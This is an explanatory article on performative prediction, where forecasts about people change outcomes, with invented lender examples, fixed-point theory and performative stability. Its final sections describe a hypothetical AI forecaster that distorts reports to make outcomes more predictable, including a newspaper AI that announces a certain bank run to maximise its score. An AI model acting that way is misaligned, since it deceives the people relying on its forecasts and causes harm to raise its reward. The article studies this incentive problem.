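# Performative prediction: how predictions about people change their outcomes, and how to measure the effect

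## How a prediction can change the outcome it predicts

A prediction is performative when making it, publishing it or acting on it changes the outcome, or the population, that it describes. Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast about a person often affects the outcome, because it tends to reach somebody who can act on it, such as a lender, a teacher, a doctor or the person concerned. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence, such as "I apologize", that performs an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea into machine learning, where the standard theory had assumed that a model doesn't change the population it learns from. According to a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*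 (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the idea appeared much earlier in economics, where Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would disturb the economy it described.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and the bank's model compares her income, debts and payment record with those of past customers and puts her risk of default at 40%. The bank lends to her, but at a higher interest rate to cover the risk. Her monthly payment is now larger than it would have been if the model had predicted a lower risk, so she is more likely to default if her boiler breaks or she is out of work for a month, and she eventually does. Perdomo and colleagues open with a similar example, which they call simplified. How much real credit scores raise the risk of default in this way is an empirical question.

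The pupil's story runs the other way. American states use early warning systems, which estimate each student's chance of graduating from high school. Suppose the system flags a boy of thirteen on the strength of his test scores. A counsellor sees the flag, the school pays for tutoring, the tutoring works, and five years later he graduates. On paper the model made a mistake. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, remark that accuracy becomes a paradoxical notion here, since a successful response to a correct warning makes the warning look wrong. (The help can also fail. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a study of Wisconsin's dropout scores that pointed to weak effects or none.)

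*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) describes a hypothetical patient, Chris, who is in a coma in intensive care. Tests of brain activity point to a "poor outcome", which could mean death or a lasting disorder of consciousness. The doctors withdraw life support because of this prognosis, and Chris dies. The prognosis would have come true even if Chris had been capable of recovery.

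### The routes from prediction to outcome

In all of these cases, the prediction goes to a professional, such as a judge, caseworker or clinician, whose decision can affect the outcome. Liu and colleagues treat such predictions as interventions. They report that over 60% of Americans live in jurisdictions that use risk scores in decisions about release before trial. But professionals may disregard the score, as caseworkers largely did in a pilot that gave some of them a tool for recommending job programmes. They may also act on it without making any difference to the person. The same model can therefore be strongly performative in one office and have no effect on outcomes in another.

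A person who learns of a prediction can also act on it without waiting for an institution to do so. Mertens gives the example of a woman who tests positive for a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer. She may choose to have a double mastectomy, after which cancer cannot develop in the removed tissue. The prediction may even be the person's own. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a student so convinced he will fail an exam that he spends his time worrying instead of studying, and then fails.

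A published prediction can change its own outcome when many people act on it. If a navigation service predicts that a side road will be the quickest way home from a concert, and enough drivers take it, the side road jams. This can happen even if the service predicts nothing about individual drivers. Governments also act on forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised Covid-19 example in which policy-makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds one half, and infections stay low. Otherwise, they do nothing and infections climb.

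In practice, a prediction can affect an outcome through more than one of these routes. A credit score affects the interest rate a lender charges, and it may also change how the borrower uses her credit cards once she has seen it. A study that tracks only the interest rate will miss this change in her behavior.

### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

The sociologist Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", explained it with a parable about a bank. In 1932, the Last National Bank is sound, with plenty of assets it can turn into cash. One Wednesday, depositors who have heard a rumour that it is insolvent queue to take their money out. The lengthening queue frightens others into doing the same, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent.

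Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour which makes it true. He thought this happens only in human affairs. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, for example, do not change its orbit. He was most troubled that people who spread a false rumour of collapse can cite the resulting collapse as proof that they were right from the start, and he called the result a "reign of error".

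Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, offers something close to a test for whether a belief fulfilled itself. Suppose a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted, so she sets harder work and shows more warmth, and the pupil does well as a result. The belief was self-fulfilling if the pupil would have done worse had she thought the pupil mediocre, but if the pupil would have done just as well, it merely reflected existing ability. The improvement also has to be real, because a teacher who only imagines it is showing confirmation bias. Biggs adds that somebody involved must mistakenly think the belief simply reflected the facts. That requirement makes sense for a theory of social delusion, but it is less useful for measuring effects. A bank that knows its rates push people into default still causes the defaults, and Mertens observes that doctors are often aware that a grim prognosis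 may fulfil itself.

Mertens divides the mechanism into four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. *Credibility* means that somebody considers the prediction reliable enough to act on, and *employment* means that somebody does act on it. *Employment sensitivity* means that the person or system responds to that action, and *realization* means that the response brings about the predicted outcome. In the borrower's case, the loan officer trusts the score and uses it to set the rate, her finances are sensitive to the rate, and she defaults. The employment condition would fail if the bank charged every customer the same rate, and the sensitivity condition would fail if the borrower were so rich that the extra interest made no difference.

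Mertens's account of realization implicitly departs from Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prediction. Mertens imagines two more coma patients, Avery and Blake, who both receive a poor prognosis and die when doctors withdraw treatment. Avery would have died anyway, but Blake would have recovered. Merton's definition covers only Blake, since only Blake's prognosis was false at the outset. Mertens calls Blake's case "transformative" and Avery's "operative", and counts both as self-fulfilling because the prognosis led to both deaths. A statistician who defines an effect as a difference between outcomes will side with Merton, since Avery would have died with or without the prognosis. But Mertens has a practical reason for grouping the cases that is hard to dismiss. Nobody can tell them apart after the fact, and the hospital's records show two correct predictions.

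A prediction can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote, but it is now usually called a self-negating prediction. The flagged pupil who graduates is one example, and most medical tests serve this purpose, since doctors look for problems in order to prevent them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One estimates the risk that a discharged patient will soon be back, and a high estimate triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The other estimates the risk of death, and a high estimate can lead to the end of life-saving treatment. Whether a prediction is self-fulfilling or self-negating depends on how people respond to it, not on the model's arithmetic. A bank that responded to high predicted risk with budgeting help or a longer repayment period might turn a self-fulfilling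 score into a self-negating one.

### Notation, and an invented lender

To measure the effect, we use X for a person's features, meaning what the institution knows about them, such as income or test scores. We use Ŷ (read "Y-hat") for the prediction and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) represents the relations among the features X, the prediction Ŷ and the outcome Y as a causal graph. One arrow runs from X to Ŷ, because the model computes the prediction from the features. Another runs from X to Y, because a low income makes default more likely whatever anyone predicts. Ordinary machine learning leaves out the third arrow, from Ŷ to Y. When it is included, X affects Y both directly and through Ŷ. The interest rate, the tutoring and the withdrawal of treatment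 are all ways that Ŷ affects Y.

The prediction does not affect X, the features it is based on. A warning about a pupil may change whether he graduates, but not the test scores he already has. Kim and Perdomo call this restricted case outcome performativity, and most attempts to measure performativity assume it.

Each person has a list of *potential outcomes*, one for every prediction the model could issue. Our borrower might repay if the bank scores her at 10% and default if it scores her at 40%. Only one of these outcomes ever happens, which causes nearly every difficulty in this subject. The *response function* gives the probability of the outcome under each possible prediction, for people with given features. The *causal effect* of a prediction is the difference in a person's expected outcome if the model had issued a different prediction, all else equal.

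An invented lender will serve as the running example. The numbers come from no real bank. The lender deals with a group of borrowers who have identical features, and reports a default risk q for them, somewhere between 0 and 1. The interest rate rises with q, and the true probability of default is then

P(Y = 1 | do(Ŷ = q)) = 0.30 + 0.20q.

The 0.30 is these borrowers' risk of default when the lender reports zero risk. The 0.20 is the strength of the performative effect, so raising the reported risk by 10 percentage points raises the default rate by 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Among a thousand borrowers, a report of 30% leads to 360 defaults and a report of 40% leads to 380. Even raising the reported risk from 0% to 100% only moves the default rate from 30% to 50%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the same kind of linear formula, which adds a multiple of the prediction to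 a base that depends on features.

The expression do(Ŷ = q) means that somebody sets the prediction to q, rather than observing that it is q. The difference is large. Suppose the lender also has an equally large group of safer borrowers, whose default probability is 0.10 + 0.20q, and it reports 10% for them and 40% for the riskier group. Then 12% of the safer borrowers default and 38% of the riskier ones. An analyst who only compares borrowers with high scores to those with low scores finds a gap of 26 points. The scores caused only 6 of those points (0.20 times the 30-point difference in reported risk). The other 20 come from the borrowers' features and would remain if the lender had never used its scores.

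Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) explain in *Actions Have Consequences* that isolating the 6 points would require assigning predictions at random, which removes the arrow from X to Ŷ. If a coin flip decided which borrowers got a report of 10% and which got 40%, both groups would contain the same mix of people, and any difference in default beyond chance could come only from the reports. Random assignment would be awkward for a bank and close to unthinkable in an intensive-care unit.

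The literature often uses two standard measures of accuracy, calibration and AUC. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies, so among people whose predicted risk is 30%, the outcome happens to 30%. The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well the model ranks people. It is the probability that the model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the lender with two groups, the AUC is about 0.67.

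Both measures compare predictions with outcomes that the predictions have already affected. Suppose the lender correctly estimated that 30% of the riskier group would default, using data from a period when it charged them its zero-risk interest rate. It then starts reporting 30%, raises their interest rate accordingly, and 36% default. The model's prediction is 6 percentage points too low from the day it goes into use, even though the lender made no statistical error. Perdomo and colleagues make the same criticism of the bank in their example, whose model is not calibrated to the outcomes that follow from acting on it.

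### Selective labels, gaming and outside drift

Several other things can spoil a model after deployment, and from inside a spreadsheet they can look much like performativity.

Selective labels are outcomes that are missing for some people because a decision prevented anyone from observing them. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to the data coming from the same decision system that the evaluator hopes to improve.

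*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of how far this can mislead even without performativity. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten are type A and one in ten are type B, and the model has a single weight, which can only rate type B above type A. If the lender had everyone's repayment on record, the best weight would be zero. But any positive weight makes the lender accept only type B, all of whom repay, and a lender that retrains on those records will push the weight to its maximum. This happens even though the applicants never change, because the lender no longer observes whether type A applicants would repay.

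A single decision can hide one outcome and change another. Refusing a loan hides whether the applicant would have repaid it. Gower-Winter and Krempl, who take insolvency as the outcome, point out that the refusal may also help to bankrupt the applicant.

People who know what a model rewards may change their features to suit it, which is called gaming. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) gives the examples of opening credit lines and cosmetically editing a CV. Computer scientists study gaming under the name strategic classification. Perdomo and colleagues count it as performative, and in the broad sense it is, because the model has changed the population. It is not outcome performativity, because the model changes people's features (X) but not their outcomes. For example, an applicant who polishes her CV is no better at the job. If she had studied for a qualification instead,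 her features and her prospects would both have improved, and this would not be gaming.

Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank might deal with the interest-rate effect by predicting default separately for each rate it could charge, but they regard gaming as harder to fix. Gaming is also hard to recognise. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe work on strategic classification as assuming that the relation between features and outcomes stays fixed while the features change. Valdrighi and colleagues note that manipulation that leaves people's chances of repaying unchanged can change that relation too, and they seem to be right. If a hundred people who are going to default make themselves look safe, the default rate among safe-looking applicants rises, and an analyst who saw only the rise could easily blame the interest rate.

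Drift can also have outside causes. A recession that arrives in the same quarter as a new credit score will raise defaults even if the score has no effect; in hospitals, Fybish and Susnjak give the ageing of the population as an example. *Performative drift* is the part of the change that the model's own predictions cause. According to *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), the usual drift-detection software cannot distinguish performative drift from drift with outside causes, because it detects that the data have changed but not why.

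### What a performative prediction should aim at

Kim and Perdomo distinguish between forecasting an outcome and steering it, either of which a school or a lender might want to do. To forecast, it should penalise the distance between prediction and outcome, for example with the squared error (ŷ − y)². To steer students towards graduation, where y = 1 means that a student graduates, a school can use the penalty 1 − y, which does not contain the prediction. The choice between the two goals matters only when predictions affect outcomes, because otherwise no prediction can steer. In that case, people who agree on all the facts about a model can still disagree about whether it is good, because they may want it for different goals.

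On one view, a prediction should come true, meaning that events should match the published figure after everybody has reacted to it. On another, a model should have the lowest possible average error on the data that its own deployment produces. Perdomo and colleagues call this average error performative risk. A predicted default rate of 50% can come true and still be a poor guide to whether any one borrower will default. A lender could lower its error by driving borrowers towards near-certain repayment or near-certain default, because their outcomes would then be easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

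The remaining view treats a prediction as something like a medical treatment, to be judged by whether it leaves the people who receive it better off. Accuracy then matters only insofar as it helps them. On the invented lender's numbers, reporting a risk of zero to every riskier borrower would produce the fewest defaults in that group. Thirty per cent would still default, so the report that helps these borrowers most is also badly inaccurate.

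## The view that a published prediction should come true

People make plans around published numbers. If the hypothetical lender predicts that 30% of borrowers will default and 36% do, investors who priced its loans using the 30% figure lose money, even if that figure would have been right had nobody acted on it. They needed a prediction that stays accurate after everyone, including the lender's own pricing department, has reacted to it.

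The requirement also guards against manipulation. A forecaster who doesn't have to publish what will happen can pick a low number to calm people or a high one to frighten them. If the number has to come true, anyone can check it against events. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats calibration as necessary for a valid probabilistic forecast.

### Morgenstern's regress and the replies of 1954

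Morgenstern objected in 1928 that economic forecasters could not meet this demand, because people's reaction to a widely believed forecast would make it wrong. *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (1998), a review of economic theory, gives the example of a good whose price people expect to rise steeply. Producers invest and make more of it, and the extra supply keeps the price from rising as much as expected. Allowing for this reaction doesn't obviously help, because if the forecaster announces a smaller rise, producers expand less and the price ends up above the forecast.

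*Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) traces the old pessimism about social forecasting to an infinite regress, which Morgenstern illustrated with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, in which case Holmes should go on to Dover after all.

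In 1954, Herbert Simon and, in a separate paper, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued that the regress does not necessarily make a correct published prediction impossible. Simon considered election polls, which might draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or towards the one who is behind (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani considered prices. They all used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, to prove that some prediction equals the outcome it causes. When the forecast is a single number, the proof can be done with pencil and paper, which is how Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it.

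We can plot the response function on a square graph, with the published prediction on the horizontal axis and the outcome that follows it on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 100%. The prediction comes true wherever the function meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, because the outcome and prediction are equal there. When the prediction is 0, the outcome can't be lower, so the function starts on or above the diagonal. When the prediction is 100%, the outcome can't be higher, so the function ends on or below it. If the function is continuous, meaning it can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must therefore meet the diagonal at least once. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to many linked forecasts, such as the prices of all the goods in a market.

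For the lender's riskier borrowers, the crossing takes one line of algebra. The report q must equal the default rate it produces:

q = 0.30 + 0.20q, so 0.80q = 0.30, and q = 0.375.

If the lender reports 37.5%, it charges the rate that goes with 37.5%, and 375 borrowers in a thousand default.

The lender could also get there by retraining, that is, by replacing each report with the default rate that followed it. Reporting 30% produces a default rate of 36%, reporting 36% produces 37.2%, and reporting 37.2% produces 37.44%. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining error. In *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Rochberg (1967) suggested that a power series can often represent such reactions to reactions. The lender's series, 30 + 6 + 1.2 + 0.24 and so on, is infinite but adds up to 37.5.

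The 1954 theorem does not depend on such a series. Its fixed-point argument shows that a correct prediction exists, but repeated correction does not always lead to it. The philosopher Roger Buck read the theorem as showing that a forecaster can reach a correct prediction provided the successive corrections converge, and Grunberg and Modigliani wrote their 1965 note to correct him.

### What the forecaster has to know

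In the conclusion that Rochberg reproduces from the 1954 paper, Grunberg and Modigliani call boundedness and continuity sufficient but not necessary for a correct public prediction. Their theorem also assumes that the forecaster can make a correct private prediction, meaning one that nobody outside the forecaster's office hears. They thought the private prediction was the harder part.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the public part is hard as well. To find the right number, the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, because the right number changes with the degree of belief. Suppose the lender's loan officers trust the score only half as much as head office assumes, so that the default rate is 0.30 + 0.10q. The self-consistent report is then 33.3%. If head office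 publishes 37.5%, the default rate will be 33.75%, and overcorrecting for its own influence will have made its forecast worse.

How much this ignorance matters depends on how people respond to a forecast. In Palacio-Vera's model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster doesn't know how widely people believe it, as long as a correct private one is possible. If everybody is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public forecast can come true even if no correct private one was possible. This is roughly what happens in Merton's story of the Last National Bank, and a forecast that comes true this way is little evidence of the forecaster's skill.

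According to a later paper, Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* gives a simple example in which no expectations are consistent with the prices they produce. Grunberg and Modigliani's judgment that the real world normally meets their conditions now looks optimistic as a general rule.

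In some settings this makes little difference. Rochberg summarises a review of research on election polls and early broadcasts of results. The review found no evidence of a large net effect on who wins and some evidence of several small effects, and it could not rule out others. If a poll moves the vote by a fraction of a point, the public and private forecasts are nearly the same, and other polling errors are larger.

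### A warning that cannot be right

The line must be drawn without lifting the pencil, but real institutions often make it jump. Suppose a health ministry applies the rule from the earlier Covid-19 example, in which a forecast above 50% triggers social distancing. With invented numbers, say the true probability of a large outbreak is 80% without distancing and 20% with it. If the ministry's forecasters publish 30%, nobody distances and the probability is 80%. If they correct the figure to 80%, the ministry acts and the probability is 20%. Every figure up to 50% leads to 80%, and every figure above 50% leads to 20%, so no published figure is right. In the drawing, the line stays level at 80% until the middle of the square, then drops to 20% without touching the diagonal.

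Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme version, in which the event is certain if the prediction is below one half and impossible otherwise. A forecaster who keeps retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever.

Under a more gradual policy, an accurate forecast would exist again, but forecasters might not find it, a possibility that Buck's reading of the theorem leaves out. Suppose the ministry phases distancing in, so that the probability of an outbreak falls in a straight line from 80% to 20% as the published forecast rises from 40% to 60%. A forecast of 50% would then come true. But if forecasters start by publishing 51%, the probability will be 47%. If they publish 47% next, it will be 59%, and if they then publish 59%, it will be 23%. Each correction overshoots by more than the last because a one-point change in the forecast moves the probability three points in the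 opposite direction. If they keep correcting this way, the probability will end up alternating between 80% and 20% indefinitely.

The forecasters could avoid this problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, one for each policy. But institutions often want only a single public number, and cutoffs are common. Perdomo mentions school counsellors, who often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability is below a fixed threshold.

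### When retraining settles down

The economists of 1954 considered one central forecast, of a price or a vote. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and together these predictions change the population. Perdomo and colleagues extend the fixed-point idea to this setting.

They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weight a credit model puts on income. The *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the population of features and outcomes that appears when model θ is in use. If predictions had no effect, D(θ) would be the same population for every θ. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

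θ_PS = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

Here Z is one person's record, ℓ is the loss (the penalty for error, such as squared error), and θ_PS is the stable model. The parameters being adjusted appear only in the loss, while the population stays fixed at the one θ_PS created. A bank that retrains a stable model on fresh data gets the same model back, so it has no reason to change it.

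For the lender with one group and one number, a prediction is stable exactly when it comes true, because the best fit under squared error is the average outcome. With a cruder model, a stable prediction may not come true for each group. Suppose the lender must report a single default rate for equal numbers of riskier and safer borrowers. If it reports q, the average default rate is 0.20 + 0.20q, so the stable report is 25%. Overall, 25% do default, but the rate is 35% among the riskier borrowers and 15% among the safer ones, so the published figure is wrong for both groups. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list this among the differences from the older economics, which had assumed that a perfect private prediction was available, while a machine-learning model may be too simple to provide one.

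Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities.

The *sensitivity*, ε, measures how strongly the population responds to the model. If two models differ by some distance, the populations they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The distance between populations is the "earth mover's" distance, the smallest average change in people's records that would turn one population into the other. When the lender raises its report by 0.10, two borrowers in a hundred move from repaying (0) to defaulting (1), an average shift of 0.02, so the lender's ε is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2.

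The *smoothness*, β, measures how much a small change in the data can change the slope of the loss, which determines the direction and size of each training step. The *strong convexity*, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A large γ means that the data determine the best model precisely, because even a slightly different model fits noticeably worse. For the lender's squared error, (y − q)², both β and γ equal 2.

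The theorem is that if ε is less than γ/β, exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it from any starting point. If two models are a distance d apart, the populations they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves at a rate of at least γ, this difference can move the best fit by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap by εβ/γ or less, and if that factor is below 1, the gap shrinks towards zero. For the lender, the factor is 0.2 × 2/2 = 0.2, and its errors shrink at exactly this rate, from 7.5 points to 1.5, then 0.3, then 0.06.

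If the condition fails, retraining may never settle, as in the phased epidemic policy, where ε is 3 and γ/β is still 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that none of the assumptions can simply be dropped. Their result for strong convexity is surprising because in ordinary machine learning, a loss that is convex but not strongly convex only slows training. Here it can keep retraining from ever settling, however weak the performative effect. In their example the loss is linear, so the best fit is always at one end of the allowed range, and even the slightest response from the population moves it to the other end. The model in the middle is stable, but retraining keeps jumping between the two ends.

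If the condition fails, the theorem can't rule out trouble, but trouble isn't certain. A bank that has never measured ε usually can't rely on the theorem either.

### Calibration without continuity

A newer result by Perdomo removes most of these conditions. It covers outcome performativity, where predictions change outcomes but not features, and allows outcomes to respond to predictions in any way, including with sudden jumps. In this setting, predictions that are calibrated against the outcomes they cause always exist, and an algorithm can find them efficiently even if the forecaster does not know the response function. In many cases, this takes about as much data and computing as an ordinary prediction problem.

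The algorithm treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who may choose outcomes to make the forecasts wrong. Before each new prediction, it adds up the past errors (outcome minus prediction), giving more weight to people with similar features and to predictions near the one it is considering. A positive total means that such predictions have been too low. If the total is positive even at a prediction of 100%, it predicts 100%, and if the total is negative even at 0%, it predicts 0%. Otherwise it looks for a prediction at which the total is zero. Whatever outcome follows, the accumulated error can grow only slowly. After n rounds the forecaster has n prediction rules, and the finished model picks one of them at random for each new person. The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many people.

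In 1954, Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani wanted the prediction to match the outcome on average. Perdomo's guarantee is stronger because it requires *multicalibration*, which means that predictions must also match outcomes within each group on a chosen list. That would rule out the lender's single figure of 25% if the list included riskier and safer borrowers as separate groups.

Choosing the forecast at random gets around the epidemic problem, much as Holmes would do best to pick his station at random. Suppose the forecasters toss a coin to decide whether to publish 50% or 50.1%. Half the time the ministry does nothing and the probability of an outbreak is 80%, and half the time it acts and the probability is 20%. On average, the outbreak happens 50% of the time, almost exactly as published.

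Readers can fairly feel cheated by this. The forecasts look calibrated to anyone who rounds to the nearest whole number, but a reader who notices the decimals can work out that "50" means 80% and "50.1" means 20%. In the case with jumps, the guarantee covers only checks that treat nearly equal predictions nearly alike. It answers Morgenstern's claim that the public must always defeat the forecaster, but somebody deciding whether to cancel a wedding would find it more useful to know which way the coin fell.

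### Forecasts that come true and do harm

Perdomo also proves that calibrated predictions of this kind can be as uninformative as possible. In the example used for the proof, the forecaster cannot tell people apart, and the probability of the event depends on the prediction. If the prediction is 50% or less, the true probability is one percentage point higher, and if it is more than 50%, the true probability is one point lower. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and slightly more than 50% is almost perfectly calibrated. But the event then has about a 50% chance of happening in every case, the prediction explains none of the variance, and the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any prediction could achieve here. Predicting 0 would have reduced the event's probability to 1% and the error to 0.01.

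The forecaster would not find this out from the data. Perdomo shows that, under squared error, predictors that are multicalibrated after publication are also performatively stable, so no rival model looks better on the data that result from publishing them. This is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

A second invented lender shows what this could mean for borrowers. It charges a high rate to a group of identical borrowers if it predicts that more than 12% of them will default, and a standard rate otherwise. At the high rate the repayments are heavier and 15% default. At the standard rate 10% do. If the lender predicts 15%, it charges the high rate and 15% default. If it predicts 10%, it charges the standard rate and 10% default. Both forecasts come true, both are stable, and the difference between them is 50 defaults in every thousand loans. (The response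 jumps at 12%, so this is also a case in which continuity fails and correct public predictions exist anyway.)

The lender's first guess determines which of the two it ends up with. A first guess of 13% leads to 15% defaults, and retraining keeps it there. A first guess of 11% leads to 10%. A lender in the worse position would have an excellent record, because it would predict 15% every year and 15% would default. An auditor might well conclude that the model is very good and has no influence on anybody.

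Defenders of the view reply that the 15% forecast was true, and that the rule that turned it into a high rate hurt the borrowers. If the rule is bad, they argue, the lender should change it and still publish an honest forecast. The view also allows a choice between forecasts that would both come true, so a lender that knows about both can publish 10% without telling anyone anything false.

Supporters of this view can add that the alternatives give a forecaster reasons to distort its predictions. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, considers a hypothetical AI forecaster whose predictions affect events, and calls a prediction a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. That is a reasonable definition of honesty for a forecaster with influence, but rewarding accuracy does not guarantee it. As a comment on *Proper scoring rules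 don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains, such a forecaster is rewarded both for being right and for making the outcome more predictable, and the second incentive can pull its report away from the truth. A borrower who learned that her lender had distorted its predictions to improve its score, or even to help her, would have reason to ignore the next one.

Stability is also more practical to check than performative risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it is a property of a single model, so a bank can check it by retraining on current data and seeing whether the model changes. To certify that a model has the lowest performative risk, the bank would have to know how every other model would have performed in use. Settling for a stable model may also sacrifice little accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues prove that when the loss is strongly convex and the sensitivity is low, stable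 models lie close to those with the lowest performative risk, although on the first lender's numbers the bound allows a gap of 20 percentage points.

The reply is a good argument against publishing false forecasts. It helps the second lender's borrowers less, because a lender can choose between two true forecasts only if it knows that both exist. The records of a bank that has always charged the high rate do not show that 10% was possible. To find out, the bank would have to offer some of these borrowers the standard rate, even though a forecast that has never been wrong supports charging them the high one.

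## The view that a model should minimise error in the world it creates

The second lender's forecast would come true whether it predicted 15% defaults or 10%, so coming true gives no reason to prefer either forecast, but average error does. If the lender reports 15% and 15% default, it is off by 0.85 on each borrower who defaults and by 0.15 on each who repays, so its average squared error is 0.1275. If it reports 10% and 10% default, the average is 0.09. A lender that minimised error after deployment would choose 10%, which is also better for its borrowers.

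In the notation of Perdomo and colleagues, the *performative risk* of a model θ is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

The *performatively optimal* model is the one with the lowest performative risk. Finding it requires accounting for how each candidate model would change the population, whereas a stable model only has to be the best one for the population it produces. The optimal model usually isn't stable, so a bank that retrained it on fresh data would end up with a different model.

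### The lender's best report

For the first lender's riskier borrowers, the default rate is p = 0.30 + 0.20q, and the expected squared error of reporting q is

PR(q) = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term is the error that remains even if the lender reports the right rate, because some borrowers default and others don't. It is largest when p is 50%. The second term is the penalty for reporting the wrong rate. Substituting for p gives 0.30 − 0.40q + 0.60q², which is lowest at q = 0.40/1.20, or 33.3%. If the lender reports that rate, 36.7% of the borrowers default.

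So the report with the lowest expected error is wrong by more than three percentage points. Its expected error is 0.2333, against 0.2344 for the self-consistent report of 37.5%. Reporting the wrong rate adds 0.0011 to the error, but the lower default rate makes outcomes more predictable, which reduces the error by 0.0022.

By pursuing accuracy, the lender prevents about eight defaults per thousand in this group but increases defaults in a group where most people default. The table adds the safer borrowers from the earlier example and a new, very risky group.

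| Group | Default rate after a report of q | Report that comes true | Report with lowest error | Defaults after the lowest-error report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 0.10 + 0.20q | 12.5% | 0% | 10% |
| Riskier | 0.30 + 0.20q | 37.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Very risky | 0.50 + 0.20q | 62.5% | 66.7% | 63.3% |

In each case the lowest-error report moves the default rate away from 50%. The lower two rows apply a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues to defaults, with specific values in their general formulas.

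These gaps are small because the effect is weak. With a stronger effect, retraining can lead to the worst possible model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a case in which the usual methods for finding a stable point converge to the model with the highest performative risk. The same happens to the lender if the default rate is 0.20 + 0.60q. Retraining then settles at a report of 50%, where half the borrowers default and the expected error is 0.25. Every other report has a lower error, and the lowest, 0.20, comes from reporting either 0% or 100%.

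### Forecasters whose pay depends on accuracy

Human experts can face the same incentive. A *scoring rule* sets a forecaster's reward according to the forecast and what then happens. It is *proper* if forecasters maximise their expected reward by reporting the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report lowers that expected reward. Penalising squared error is strictly proper, and so is rewarding the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Both guarantees assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

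Without that assumption, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, every strictly proper scoring rule has situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which a different forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild smoothness assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

The lender's numbers show why. Suppose an expert shades the self-consistent 37.5% down to 36.5%. The default rate falls to 37.3%, so the report is 0.8 points too low, which costs the expert 0.00006 in squared error. The slightly more predictable outcomes save 0.0005, about eight times as much. The cost of a small distortion grows with its square while the saving grows in proportion to it, so some distortion nearly always pays. (The exception, under squared error, is a self-consistent rate of exactly 50%,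 where a small shift hardly affects predictability.)

Oesterheld and colleagues also imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run. Under their formula for how readers respond, the AI would get its best expected score under squared error by announcing that a run is certain. The chance of a run would then be 94.6%, whereas a forecast of 10% would have kept it at 10%.

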